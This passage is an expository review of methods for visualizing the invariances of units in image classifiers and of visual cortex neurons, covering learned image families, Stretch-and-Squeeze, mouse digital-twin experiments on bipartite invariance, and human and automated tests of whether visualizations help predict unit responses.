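A set of six images leaves gaps, and averaging two of the images may not produce a valid one in between. In *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to generate the whole family of images for one neuron.

The network takes a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and an extra number z, called a latent value, and outputs the pixel's gray level. Running it for every pixel with the same z produces one image, and changing z slightly produces a slightly different one. The network has eight hidden layers of 15 units. The coordinates pass through sines and cosines of random frequencies before entering the network, and these frequencies control how fine the patterns can be.

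Training changes the weights of the drawing network, while the model of the neuron stays fixed. For an image Iᵢ drawn from the value zᵢ, the objective is

h(Iᵢ)/h_max + c · log [mean over near j of exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / mean over far k of exp(sᵢₖ/τ)].

Here h_max is the neuron's response to its best image, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between two images. The numerator covers images with similar values of z, and the denominator covers the rest. This second part, the contrastive term, favors images that resemble their neighbors and differ from distant members of the family. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter, and c weights the whole term.

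If all the images are identical, the logarithm is 0. If z shifts the stripes in a complex cell's images through one full cycle of phases, the logarithm is about 1, with τ = 1 and points within a tenth of a cycle on either side counted as near.

Spreading a simple cell's images slightly around its single best phase lowers activation in proportion to the square of the spread. The contrastive reward also grows with the square, so below a certain weight c the best family is a single repeated image. In the tests by Baroni and colleagues, the family for a simple cell did collapse to one image. With the smallest-distance objective, the reward grows in direct proportion to the spread, so some spread always improves the objective. This is why the simple cell's diverse images were about 9° apart at λ = 2.56.

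They also tested model neurons that ignore phase, orientation or both. Whether the method recovered the full family depended on choices made before training.

- When z ran in a circle, the images covered all phases of a complex cell almost perfectly. When z ran along a line with two ends, they covered only half the circle, because the contrastive term pushed the two ends apart.
- With two latent values and τ = 0.3, the network learned phase and orientation and assigned one to each value. At τ = 10, it learned only phase and ignored the second value.
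- When z ran in a circle but the neuron tolerated only a 90° range of orientations, the family either covered the range twice or contained a sudden jump.

A smooth family of images can therefore be incomplete even if every image in it strongly activates the neuron. Training with several temperatures and numbers of latent values is worthwhile before concluding that a neuron is not invariant to some change.

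### Comparing families across neurons

Bashiri and colleagues extended the method to compare neurons whose receptive fields differ in position, size and orientation. They learn the family of images for one neuron, freeze the drawing network, and then shift, rotate, stretch or shear its pixel coordinates to make the whole family activate a second neuron as strongly as possible. If the average response is close to the second neuron's maximum, that neuron tolerates at least the variation in the first neuron's family.

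A simple cell's single striped patch can fully activate a complex cell after alignment, but a complex cell's family of images includes phases that do not activate the simple cell. Measuring each neuron's response to the other's images therefore shows which neuron is more tolerant.

They tested 36 simulated neurons, six each of six types, and grouped them by how strongly each neuron's family of images activated the other neurons. The groups matched the true types. They then studied digital twins of 100 neurons from the primary visual cortex of two macaques, chosen from 458 because the model predicted their responses best. These neurons formed five groups, including a large group of simple cells and another of complex cells. One of the smaller groups preferred checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes to them.

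Repeating the analysis from different random starts gave similar but not identical groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.75 (1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement). Families learned on one digital twin also activated the same neurons in a second twin, which had a different architecture, 89% as strongly as the second twin's own families did, so the families are less likely to be artifacts of one model. The number of groups is less certain, since the researchers chose it partly by looking at the images, and they could not rule out errors in the recordings.

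Cadena and colleagues had earlier applied their search to a network that predicts the responses of monkey neurons from the same brain area. They saw only simple and complex cells and concluded that these neurons probably have no other major invariances. The small groups make that conclusion look premature, but they don't prove that the discrete search missed something, because Bashiri and colleagues used different recordings and a different model.

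Neither of these methods has published results for units in an image classifier. Learning and matching took 15 to 20 minutes on a graphics processor for each macaque neuron, or 25 to 33 hours for all 100. Because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of neurons, the 256 channels of VGG-19's conv3_1 would take roughly 160 to 220 hours at the same speed. The alignment could show which channels are rotated copies of each other, but it would discard where in the receptive field a pattern must appear, so researchers would have to record that separately.

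### Moving far from one reference image

All the searches so far follow a gradient, which requires access to the network's internals or a good model of the neuron. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method of Tausani and colleagues, needs only the unit's response to each image and a measure of the distance between images.

It starts from a reference image x*, usually the unit's best image, and scores each candidate x in two ways:

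stretch = ‖a(x) − a(x*)‖, to maximize,

squeeze = |h(x) − h(x*)|, to minimize.

Here a(x) is either the list of pixel values or the activations in a chosen earlier layer, and h(x) is the unit's activation. A generator turns each code, a list of 4,096 numbers, into a candidate image. An evolutionary algorithm proposes a batch of codes, ranks the resulting images by Pareto fronts, as described earlier, and shifts its next proposals toward the codes whose images ranked highest.

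In the earlier test on 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the method stretched pixels and produced ten images for each unit from different random starts. Activation fell by an average of 34%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across units. The average pixel distance between the images and the reference was 271. The largest possible distance is 388 for a color image 224 pixels wide with values from 0 to 1, so a typical pixel value changed by about 70% of the full range from dark to bright. Ordinary rotations, shifts and changes of size produced smaller pixel distances, and the most extreme of them reduced activation more.

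How the images varied depended on where Tausani and colleagues measured the distance. They varied mainly in brightness and contrast for pixels, mainly in texture for a middle layer, and in viewpoint or the number of objects for a late layer. A simple classifier could tell from the images which distance had been used. Its accuracy was over 80% for the adversarially trained network and nearly perfect for an ordinary one, compared with 33% for guessing. The choice of distance therefore partly determines which invariances a search finds.

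Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories, this time starting from photographs. People recognized the images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from the ordinary one. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best after pixel stretching and declined with the depth of the stretched layer. For the ordinary network, it was best after late-layer stretching. The varied images show that the adversarially trained network and people differ more in what they ignore as the changes become more abstract. That network's single best images alone would have suggested no such difference, because people recognized them about as well as photographs.

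The main targets were output units, so early units would require the same precautions as in a diverse search. The distance would have to be measured only within the receptive field, because a field 24 pixels wide takes up about 1% of a 224-pixel image. The contrast would also need a fixed limit.

A more basic difference is that each of the ten images has to be far from the reference, but not from the other nine. For a perfect complex cell at fixed contrast, the image farthest from a striped patch is the same patch with light and dark swapped. Ten successful runs could all produce that image and miss the phases in between. Repeating the search from several references would help, as would moving each new image away from the earlier results as well as the reference.

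### Choosing a method

For an early unit in a network whose gradients are available, it makes sense to look at photographs first, then run a diverse search, and then test the transformations it suggests. Learning a family of images is worthwhile when the range between the images matters or when many units need comparing.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top photographs | A large image collection | Rare images, and which feature matters | A first look and a check on other methods |
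| Random restarts | Gradients | Everything between the peaks | Testing the optimizer |
| Starts from clustered photographs | Gradients, images, a number of clusters | Phase, and kinds of image whose searches merge | Late units with distinct kinds of input |
| Sampling from a generator | A generator and gradients | Unusual images | Natural-looking examples for late units |
| Chosen transformations | A list of transformations | Anything not on the list | Measuring a suspected tolerance |
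| Gram-matrix diversity | Gradients, a diversity weight | Changes of position and phase | Finding different textures |
| Smallest-distance diversity | Gradients, a diversity weight, a threshold | Images between those in the set | Finding unknown tolerances in early units |
| Learned family | Gradients, a latent shape, a temperature | Tolerances that do not fit the latent shape | Continuous ranges and comparisons between units |
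| Stretch-and-Squeeze | Unit responses, a generator, a reference image | Images at moderate distances | Late units and systems without gradients |

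## Checking that the variation belongs to the unit

A unit in an image classifier always gives the same activation for the same image, so if six different images all bring it to 90% of its maximum, that is enough to show that it tolerates the differences between them. A description of the unit based on those images can still be wrong, because how the images differ depends on more than the unit.

The distance measure and the image prior influence which changes appear, and the starting images can leave traces in the finished ones. The search can also find changes that never occur in photographs. The unit does tolerate these changes, but that doesn't affect how the network processes photographs. A digital twin may also predict a neuron's response wrongly.

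### A checklist of controls

Each check below can produce a result that counts against a claimed invariance, such as "this unit responds to a grid at any angle".

| Check | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Measure the activation for every image as displayed, with pixel values clipped and rounded | Some images fall below the threshold |
| Run the same search on a model cell with no invariance | Its images vary about as much |
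| Move the same distance from the best image in random directions | These images activate the unit as strongly as the diverse set |
| Replace the part that varies with gray | The activation hardly changes, so the unit ignores that part |
| Compare the responses of other units in the layer | None of them distinguishes the images, so the invariance is not specific to this unit |
| Start from noise, from photographs and from the best image | The kind of variation depends on the start |
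| Measure distance in pixels and in an earlier layer | The variation appears with only one of them |
| Remove the image prior or use another | The shared feature or the variation disappears |
| For a digital twin, train a second model or record from the neuron | The images activate the neuron only in the first model |
| Look for photographs that activate the unit strongly | There are none, or they do not vary in this way |
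| Build new images from the description | They activate the unit weakly, or a rival description works as well |

For images with the same norm, a weighted-sum unit's response depends only on the angle between the image and the unit's best image. The random-direction check works because all such images at the same distance from the best image therefore activate the unit equally.

Shifting a striped patch by 60° of phase, for instance, lowers a simple cell's response to 50%, and so does any other change of the same size. An energy model still responds at 100% to the shifted patch, but an unrelated change of the same size lowers its response to 25%. If random images equally far from the original excite the unit as strongly as the diverse set does, the set shows only how broad the unit's peak is.

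Rerunning the search with a different distance measure is a less decisive check. Suppose the images for a grid unit vary in angle when the search measures distance in the preceding layer, but not when it measures distance in pixel space. The rotated grids still activate the unit, so it does tolerate rotation, but calling rotation its main invariance would be hard to justify.

Cadena and colleagues ran some of these checks on VGG-19. They compared trained weights with random ones, and they made new images from texture crops and from averages of image pairs. They do not report searches without the prior or with a different distance measure, or a test with random images at matched distances. These checks would take little compute. Until someone runs them, the descriptions of the grid and circle units rest mostly on how their six images look.

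### Showing the images to the neurons

A much fuller set of checks comes from neuroscience. Ding and colleagues adapted the 2018 search to digital twins of mouse primary visual cortex, then tested the images on the neurons themselves. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons with calcium imaging, a microscope technique that makes active neurons light up. Overnight, they trained four networks to predict the responses and synthesized images for selected neurons using the average of the networks' predictions. The next day, they found the same neurons again and showed the mice the new images.

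For each neuron, they found the best image x* and then a diverse set of 20 images by minimizing

L = (1/n) Σ max(0.85 − h(xᵢ)/h(x*), 0) − λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term penalizes only images whose predicted response is below 85% of the response to the best image. Unlike in the 2018 objective, where more activation always improves the score, activation above this threshold adds nothing, so the search can lower it to 85% for even a tiny gain in distance. Letting one of the 20 images fall one percentage point below the threshold adds a penalty of 0.01/20 = 0.0005. This penalty is the same for every neuron because the formula divides each response by the neuron's best one. Ding and colleagues then kept the set from the largest λ at which all 20 images stayed above 85%.

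They changed three other parts of the search:

- They measured distance in pixels, inside a mask fitted to the neuron's best image. Differences that the network's earlier layers discard therefore still count, while differences outside the mask do not.
- They used no learned image prior. Instead, they blurred the gradient slightly and reset the brightness and contrast of the images after every step.
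- They started from 20 noisy copies of the best image instead of from pure noise.

Dropping the prior removes one possible source of misleading features, but starting from the best image adds another. The set of images may stay close to one activation maximum and miss a different kind of image that activates the unit equally well.

Ding and colleagues also checked that their procedure does not create variety by itself. They simulated 60 simple and 60 complex cells, added noise to their responses to 5,000 photographs, and trained networks on the noisy data as if it came from a mouse. The search produced nearly identical patches for the simple cells and patches with different phases for the complex cells.

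In the recordings, the diverse images drove their neurons to 75% ± 3% of the response to the best image, compared with the 85% that the search had required in the model. The 75% is the slope of a line fitted across 500 neurons from eight mice, so individual neurons could be above or below it. The shortfall is statistically clear but modest, given that the networks' predictions were far from perfect, with a median correlation of 0.71 with the recorded responses to new photographs after correction for noise in the recordings.

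Even with an average of 75%, a few images could still fail to work. To check this, Ding and colleagues showed ten images from each neuron's set 20 times each, for 149 neurons in two mice. About 18% of these images produced a response significantly below 85% of the best. Based on how often their test would detect a drop of a given size, they estimated that a typical image reaches 64% to 73% of the best response. A minimum of 85% in the model therefore corresponds to roughly 70% in the animal. A classifier has no such gap, because the search uses the unit's activation directly.

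The mice might also have been unable to see the differences. Mouse vision is blurry, and a neuron's weak response to changes in fine detail would mean little if no neuron in the area registered them. Ding and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish two images from the same set using the recorded activity of the whole population. Its median accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the visual cortex does register differences that barely affect the single neuron's response.

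### Closer images that work less well

For the distance check, Ding and colleagues used two kinds of control image, all closer to the best image than any member of the diverse set was. They made the first kind by changing the best image in random directions, and found the second by searching more than 40 million patches of photographs for ones close to it.

In 318 neurons from five mice, the random changes produced 55% of the response to the diverse set, and the natural patches produced 63%. If the neurons only took weighted sums, both would have produced at least as strong a response as the diverse images. The shortfall is the study's strongest evidence that the diverse sets follow particular directions in which the response stays high, rather than just collecting images near the peak.

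The evidence is weaker for individual neurons. Only 37% of the neurons responded significantly less to the random changes, and 32% to the natural patches, even before correction for the number of tests. The mice saw each of these images only once, which makes single-neuron comparisons noisy. The published objective for the random images is also a problem for anyone repeating the control, because it keeps pushing the images away after they reach the intended distance. It probably lacks an absolute value or a cutoff.

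### Repeating the search in other ways

For 97 neurons, Ding and colleagues changed one part of their procedure at a time. They started the search from pure noise, retrained the networks from other random weights, used one network instead of the average of four, and switched to a different network architecture. They also replaced pixel distance with a distance based on the predicted responses of the whole population, and replaced the search with a network that learns a continuous family of images.

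To compare the results, they described each image by the responses it would produce in another mouse's digital twin. Under every change, a neuron's new set resembled its original set more than it resembled other neurons' sets, and was similarly varied. In the study's preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) add that the sets made with population distance also drove the real neurons about as well as the originals.

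These results show that a neuron's set of visualizations does not depend on one lucky starting point or one network. They are weaker evidence that the sets reveal the same invariance. Two sets for the same neuron share the feature that drives it, so they would resemble each other more than they resemble another neuron's set even if one varied in phase and the other in stripe width. Finding similar amounts of variety in both sets does not rule this out either. A better test would compare how the images differ within each set, for example by checking whether the same pixels vary in both.

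Another experiment in the study indicates how much a neuron's diversity index depends on the model. For 399 neurons in three mice, Ding and colleagues compared networks trained on responses to photographs with networks trained on the predictions of a digital twin that had learned from movies. A neuron's index in one model correlated with its index in the other at only 0.46, so one explains about a fifth of the variation in the other. Yet the images from the movie-based models drove the neurons at 80% of the response to their best images. A set of images can therefore drive a neuron well in the animal even though the neuron's measured tolerance remains uncertain.

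### How often photographs reach this level

Photographs can show whether the variation also occurs in images that the search did not produce. Ding and colleagues ran 41 million crops through the digital twins, and 0.006% reached the 85% level. These were spread unevenly across neurons, and only 37% of neurons had more than 20. If the 0.006% is an average over neurons, it amounts to about 2,500 crops per neuron, so a minority of neurons must account for nearly all of them.

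For the neurons with enough crops, the photographs support the synthesized sets because they looked much like the synthesized images, though they varied less. For the other 63%, there are too few photographs at this level to confirm or contradict what the search found.

The 0.006% is probably too high an estimate of how often photographs drive these neurons so strongly, because Ding and colleagues matched each crop's contrast to that of the best image, which turned faint patterns into strong ones. We may therefore learn little about what the neuron does most of the time from a description based on a diverse set.

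How much this matters depends on how the brain uses weak responses. Ding and colleagues take the rarity of strong responses as a sign of a sparse code, in which a neuron is mostly quiet and its occasional strong responses carry much of the information. If so, it makes sense to focus on the images that produce the strongest responses. But *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used predicted responses to 200,000 natural-looking images and found substantial groups of neurons in three mouse visual areas that did not respond sparsely. According to the paper's 2026 version, one set of features excites such neurons and a different set suppresses them. A search for strongly activating images can show only the exciting features, however varied the images are.

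### A fixed part beside a part that can shift

Some of the mouse neurons looked like simple cells, a few looked like complex cells, and some responded to crops of a texture. For many others, the images agreed in one part of the receptive field and differed in the rest, where they looked like crops from a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. Such a neuron keeps responding when the texture shifts in one part of its receptive field, but only if the other part contains a particular pattern in a fixed place.

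They turned this impression into a recipe for new images:

image = m_V · T + m_F · x*.

Here T is a crop from an optimized texture, x* is the best image, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and fixed parts of the image. To find the variable part, the researchers ranked the pixels by how much they differed across the 20 images and took the most variable ones. They optimized a new texture for each of several sizes of the variable part, then kept the version with the best balance of predicted response and variety.

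In the recordings, images made this way produced 86% of the response to the diverse set, while crops of one texture covering the whole receptive field produced 31%.

The comparison gives the two-part recipe an advantage, because that recipe copies some of the best image and the one-texture recipe does not. If the fixed part covered nearly the whole field, the two-part recipe would succeed for any neuron, including a simple cell. To address this, Ding and colleagues left out neurons whose images consisted mostly of the fixed part, and the responses to the remaining images were still strong. They also tested a recipe that blends the best image with a texture over the whole field, without dividing it into parts. Its images resembled the original sets less than the two-part recipe's did, and they were less effective. Another recipe, with a separate shifting texture in each part, also did worse.

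They then removed or replaced one part at a time.

| Change | Response that remained |
|---|---|
| Best image without the fixed part | 74% |
| Best image without the variable part | 33% |
| Two-part image with random photograph content in the fixed part | 55% |
| Two-part image with another neuron's texture in the variable part | 74% |

The second row shows that the neuron's response depends more on the variable part than on the rest, so that part does not vary merely because it has no effect on the response.

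Ding and colleagues conclude that a strong response requires both parts, but this seems overstated for the fixed part. Without it, the best image still produced 74% of its original response, about as much as the diverse images do. Traces of the removed part stayed visible at the edges and may have kept the response up, and restoring the contrast after removal would also strengthen what was left. The drop to 55% is better evidence that the fixed part matters, since the wrong content there seems to lower the response more than no content does. The 74% in the last row suggests that the neurons are only moderately selective about the texture.

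In about 77% of neurons, the variable part responded best to finer patterns than the fixed part did, much like the high-low frequency detectors in image classifiers. Ding and colleagues therefore suspected that the neurons help find the edges of objects. They ran a million crops of bird photographs with hand-marked outlines through the digital twins. In the crops that activated a neuron most, the bird's outline tended to follow the border between the neuron's two parts. This is a useful check because the images were not synthesized, although the responses to them were predicted by the model rather than recorded.

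The two-part description is still a simplification. It allows a texture to shift either freely or not at all, and it leaves out any interaction between the parts. Ding and colleagues also think these neurons probably tolerate other changes besides shifts.

### An earlier conclusion about monkeys

Cadena and colleagues had reached a very different conclusion in 2018. Their search on a three-layer network fitted to neurons in monkey primary visual cortex (V1) found only simple and complex cells, so they inferred that there are "likely no other major features V1 cells are invariant to".

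The inference has some basis, because Cadena and colleagues' search does not specify the changes in advance. But failing to find another invariance is informative only if the network would have learned such an invariance from the recordings and the search would then have found it. They had tested the search on a model complex cell, but not on a cell with a more unusual tolerance. They did not show the images to the monkeys, and they do not report how many neurons they examined or how they chose the examples.

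The network's small size probably doesn't explain why they saw no two-part neurons, because the mouse networks also had three convolutional layers. A difference between the species is more plausible. Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues report in *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice* that a mouse neuron's preferred orientation can differ across its receptive field, unlike in the Gabor-like fields of primates. Ding and colleagues say that their findings need to be compared with other species, including monkeys.

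In nine of the 14 mice used for most of the experiments, Ding and colleagues picked neurons with varied image sets. They predicted how varied each neuron's images would be from the size of its receptive field, kept the neurons whose images were more varied than predicted, and drew from the upper half of those, roughly the most varied quarter. In the other five mice, they drew at random from all neurons with reliable and well-predicted responses, about 79% of those recorded, and they report that the findings held there too. Picking varied neurons makes sense for testing whether an invariance is real, but the main percentages aren't necessarily typical of the mouse visual cortex.

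The mouse results show that a primary visual cortex can contain neurons that are neither simple nor complex, and that this kind of search can find them, but they do not refute the claim about monkeys. The small groups of macaque neurons found with learned invariance manifolds are more direct evidence against the 2018 conclusion, although nobody has yet confirmed this finding by showing the images to the animals.

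## Whether the images help people predict a unit's responses

If a set of images shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied the set should be able to tell which of two new images activates the unit more. Their accuracy tests how well the set describes the unit, and 50% would be no better than guessing.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether Cadena and colleagues' diverse sets of images help people predict a unit's responses. The closest experiments used the method from *Feature Visualization*, which has its own diversity term.

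### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on a network's intermediate layers in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They used InceptionV1 and averaged each channel's activation over all positions. In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a channel and nine that minimize its activation. These were either photographs or synthesized images. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought strongly activates the channel.

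The first experiment had ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, and covered 45 channels from nine layers. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them laypeople, and showed no significant difference between laypeople and experts. The table also includes an online repeat and a later occlusion test.

| Test | No reference images | Synthesized images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
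| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak images | – | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong image | – | 64% | 73% |
| Online repeat | – | 65% | 84% |
| Occlusion test, nine strong images | 60% | 67–68% | 66–67% |

Synthesized images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. Part of that advantage may have little to do with understanding the channel. If a channel responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that activate it most will usually show whole faces. A participant who concludes that it responds to dog faces is wrong but will still choose the right photograph, because the eyes usually appear with whole faces in the test photographs too.

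### Choosing between two covered patches

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test that separates a feature from its usual surroundings. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered a different part of each with a plain square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation as much as possible and the other where it reduced the activation as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more.

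The main experiment tested 18 channels from nine layers, with 50 online participants for each type of reference image. Synthesized images made participants only seven or eight percentage points more accurate than having no reference images, and photographs helped about as much. People can score above 50% without any references because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter. Always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch is correct 63% of the time.

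Photographs had a 19-point advantage in the same paper's online repeat of the first test, but none in the occlusion test. This fits the idea that photographs help partly by showing what usually appears alongside a feature. It is not conclusive, because the occlusion test is hard with any reference images. Two of the researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher on it than the online participants.

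### Results for early layers

The earliest layer in both studies was mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1. It seemed slightly harder than most layers with both kinds of reference image, although Borowski and colleagues had expected early layers to be easier with synthesized images. One of its channels distinguishes horizontal from vertical stripes. The difference was obvious in the photographs but surprisingly unclear in the synthesized images, where the lines seemed to run in random directions. Seven of ten participants answered correctly with the synthesized images and eight with the photographs.

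Borowski and colleagues suspect that the diversity term and settings they had not tuned for each layer contributed to the unclear images. It is plausible that the diversity term contributed if its weight was too large.

In the occlusion test, the only channel with a score clearly below 50% came from mixed3b, the next layer. The test may be poorly suited to early layers. Its square covers 16% of the photograph, and an early channel often responds to texture across the whole picture, so covering one part reduces the activation about as much as covering another.

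### More networks and harder photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. They left out the first convolutional layers because those filters can be inspected directly. Accuracy with photographs was about 80% across the networks, and neither larger networks nor more training data improved it. Synthesized images were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tested them, though they worked better for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than for an ordinary one.

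For two of the networks, the researchers also used test photographs with slightly less extreme activations, from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell almost to 50% with synthesized images and also dropped sharply with photographs. Images that activate a unit near its peak therefore gave people little help in predicting even moderately weaker responses.

The researchers' choice of diversity weight may have made the synthesized images less useful. They used the largest weight at which the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. Cadena and colleagues used a similar rule, but their threshold, 90% of the maximum activation reached by synthesis, was probably much higher. Borowski and colleagues found that synthesized images activated channels about ten times as strongly as the top photographs. If that ratio holds here, images needed to reach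 only about 10% of the synthesized maximum, which lets the diversity term fill most of an image with unrelated content. Repeating the test with a smaller weight would show how much this matters.

Even if people predicted a unit's responses accurately on a sample of photographs, they could still be wrong about other photographs. Geirhos and others argue in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that a visualization cannot guarantee how a unit behaves on ordinary images unless we already assume a lot about the unit.

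### Why these tests say little about diversity

Borowski and colleagues used the diversity term only when they showed several images. In their second experiment, accuracy rose from 64% with one synthesized image to 72% with nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones. The improvement could come from the number of images, their diversity or the weakly activating images. Other conditions isolate the effect of the weakly activating images, but the experiment did not compare nine diverse images with nine similar ones.

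The tests also measured whole channels, which tolerate shifts even if their individual units do not. Knowing that a single unit responds the same way at any phase would therefore not help people choose the right photograph. The Gram-matrix diversity term also does not favor different phases. So the modest scores are not evidence against diverse sets for single units, such as the six circles from VGG-19.

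### Correct answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the two-photograph test. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the test photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. Some of the accuracy in earlier two-photograph tests may therefore come from recognizing what a unit does not respond to.

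To prevent this, Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the part of a new photograph where a feature appears, or to describe the feature in words. They tested features, each a combination of units, from the last layers of six vision transformers. Participants saw one synthesized image, nine photographs and maps of where the feature was active. Median location scores ranged from 71 to 86, where 50 is chance.

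People's confidence in their descriptions was a poor guide to accuracy. They were most confident for a network called DINOv2, which had the lowest location score. Images that seem easy to describe can therefore still lead to a wrong description.

The choice of synthesis method may also matter. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an occlusion test with 174 people in which accuracy varied across four visualization conditions. The test covered only output units, but it is a reason not to generalize from one type of synthesized image to all of them.

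### Replacing people with automated judges

Tests with people are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate them. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an automated test that compares each of two test images with nine images that strongly activate the unit. It selects the test image with the higher maximum similarity to any of the nine. Colin and colleagues report that a later measure by Zimmermann and others, based on perceptual similarity, correlates with people's results.

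Diversity could improve prediction by a judge of this type. Suppose the judge compares pixels, and the unit is a complex cell that ignores phase. Each test pair contains a patch of stripes that activate the unit, shown at a random phase, and a patch unrelated to any reference.

With one reference image, the right patch's similarity is the cosine of the phase difference, which is positive only half the time, so the judge scores 50%, no better than guessing. With six evenly spaced phases, one reference is always within 30° of the right patch, so the similarity is at least 0.87 and the judge is always correct. For a simple cell, one image is enough, because every striped patch that activates the cell has a positive similarity to the cell's best image. People, and judges that use a better similarity measure, may recognize stripes at a new phase from a single example, so extra images could help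 them less.

Newer studies use language models as judges. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), GPT-5.4 looks at 20 images that strongly activate a neuron, describes the feature, and makes predictions for ten test images. It did meaningfully better than a random baseline in five trials of 100 neurons each. The researchers also varied the number of top images the judge used to rate neurons. The results began to stabilize at around 20 images, which suggests six may be too few for such a judge.

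*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses text instead of images as evidence. A language model reads captions of image patches along with a unit's activation for each patch and proposes an explanation. A model then simulates the activations. This method is a poor fit for early units because a caption such as "a close-up of a green, grassy field" omits the angle, width and phase of any lines, which may be what the unit responds to or ignores.

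*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) points out that switching off a neuron or covering part of an image can show what a model relies on, but not whether a verbal description of the neuron is correct.

### Describing monkey neurons in words

In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) tested verbal descriptions by turning them back into images. They used digital twins of 438 neurons in monkey V1 and 205 in V4, a later visual area.

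1. Run 1.2 million photographs through the digital twin and select the 15 with the highest predicted responses.
2. Have a language model write a detailed caption for each photograph.
3. Have it summarize the captions as a description of what drives the neuron, what may vary, and how the feature is arranged.
4. Turn the description into several prompts and generate new images from them.
5. Rotate, resize and shift each image to find the version with the highest predicted response.

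In both V1 and V4, the predicted response to the best generated image exceeded the 95th percentile of predicted responses to photographs for 96.1% of neurons. When Lad and colleagues rotated, resized and shifted random images in the same way, only 8.1% of V1 neurons and 8.8% of V4 neurons reached that level. The content of the descriptions clearly matters, at least in the models, but Lad and colleagues did not show the generated images to the monkeys.

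The 95th percentile can still be far below a neuron's maximum, as it was for the mouse neurons that Ding and colleagues studied. The last step also makes the test easier for V1, where orientation, stripe width and position matter most, because the search can correct all three. For example, an image of stripes at the wrong angle could pass after the search rotates it. A description of another neuron would be a stricter control than random images.

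The test is even weaker at checking which features can vary. The score uses each neuron's best image, so a description that wrongly calls a feature variable can still pass if one image happens to have the right version of that feature. The images generated for one V4 neuron that responds to eye-like shapes produced extreme predicted responses, even though they did not fully capture the neuron's tolerance to background color. Testing an invariance would require generating images that differ only in the property that may vary and checking that all of them produce a strong response.

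Lad and colleagues also derived descriptions of what suppresses neurons. Images from these descriptions pushed 97.6% of the tested V4 neurons below the 5th percentile, but only 56.6% of those in V1. This may be because the features early neurons respond to are harder to put into words. If so, images would be more useful than verbal descriptions for early layers.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether diverse sets help, an experiment would have to vary the reference images and keep everything else the same. For single units in a layer such as VGG-19's conv3_1, each group of participants could see one of the following:

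- the unit's best synthesized image,
- six synthesized images from a search without a diversity term,
- six synthesized images from a diverse search at the 90% threshold,
- the six photograph patches that activate the unit most,
- six photograph patches chosen to differ as much as possible while still activating the unit strongly,
- no reference images.

Comparing the two sets of six synthesized images would separate the effect of diversity from the effect of the number of images. The varied photographs matter because the top six photographs may be near-duplicates, and that would give the diverse search an unfair advantage. Leaving out weakly activating reference images would prevent participants from answering by elimination.

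The test images should include new photograph patches that activate the unit strongly, moderately and weakly, all the size of the receptive field and equal in contrast. A second kind of trial could show two altered copies of the best image, both at the same pixel distance from it. One alteration would barely affect the unit's activation, and the other would lower it. A participant who has seen only the best image would have little basis for choosing between them.

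The experiment should include units that behave like simple cells as well as units with large tolerances. If diversity helps by revealing invariances, it should improve predictions for the tolerant units and make little difference for the others. An equal improvement in both groups would suggest another cause, such as clearer images.

The experiment would need roughly 1,100 independent answers per group to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between 75% and 80% accuracy. Differences between units would increase that number. The 2023 study collected about 2,500 answers per network for each type of reference image, so the experiment would be feasible.

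## One feature that varies, or several features in one unit

The same activations on a diverse set of images can fit different interpretations of a unit. The images may complete a simple description, such as "curves, whatever their color", or show that an earlier description was too narrow. They may also show that no single feature accounts for the unit's responses, which would make the unit polysemantic.

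### Four units from InceptionV1

*Feature Visualization* has an example of each case and one that is harder to classify. All four units come from layers after the five that researchers call early vision, so they are better illustrations of the reasoning than of early layers.

Unit 97 of mixed4a, the sixth layer, is the best candidate for a unit whose description is correct but incomplete. The diversity term produced four different images for it, all of them curvy. The case for "curves" is strongest if the description covers everything the images share and nothing that differs between them. A complex cell meets this standard perfectly, because its preferred patterns vary only in phase, which is a single number. The curve unit falls short because four images do not show whether patterns in between also activate it, so "curves" could be a shared label for four separate patterns.

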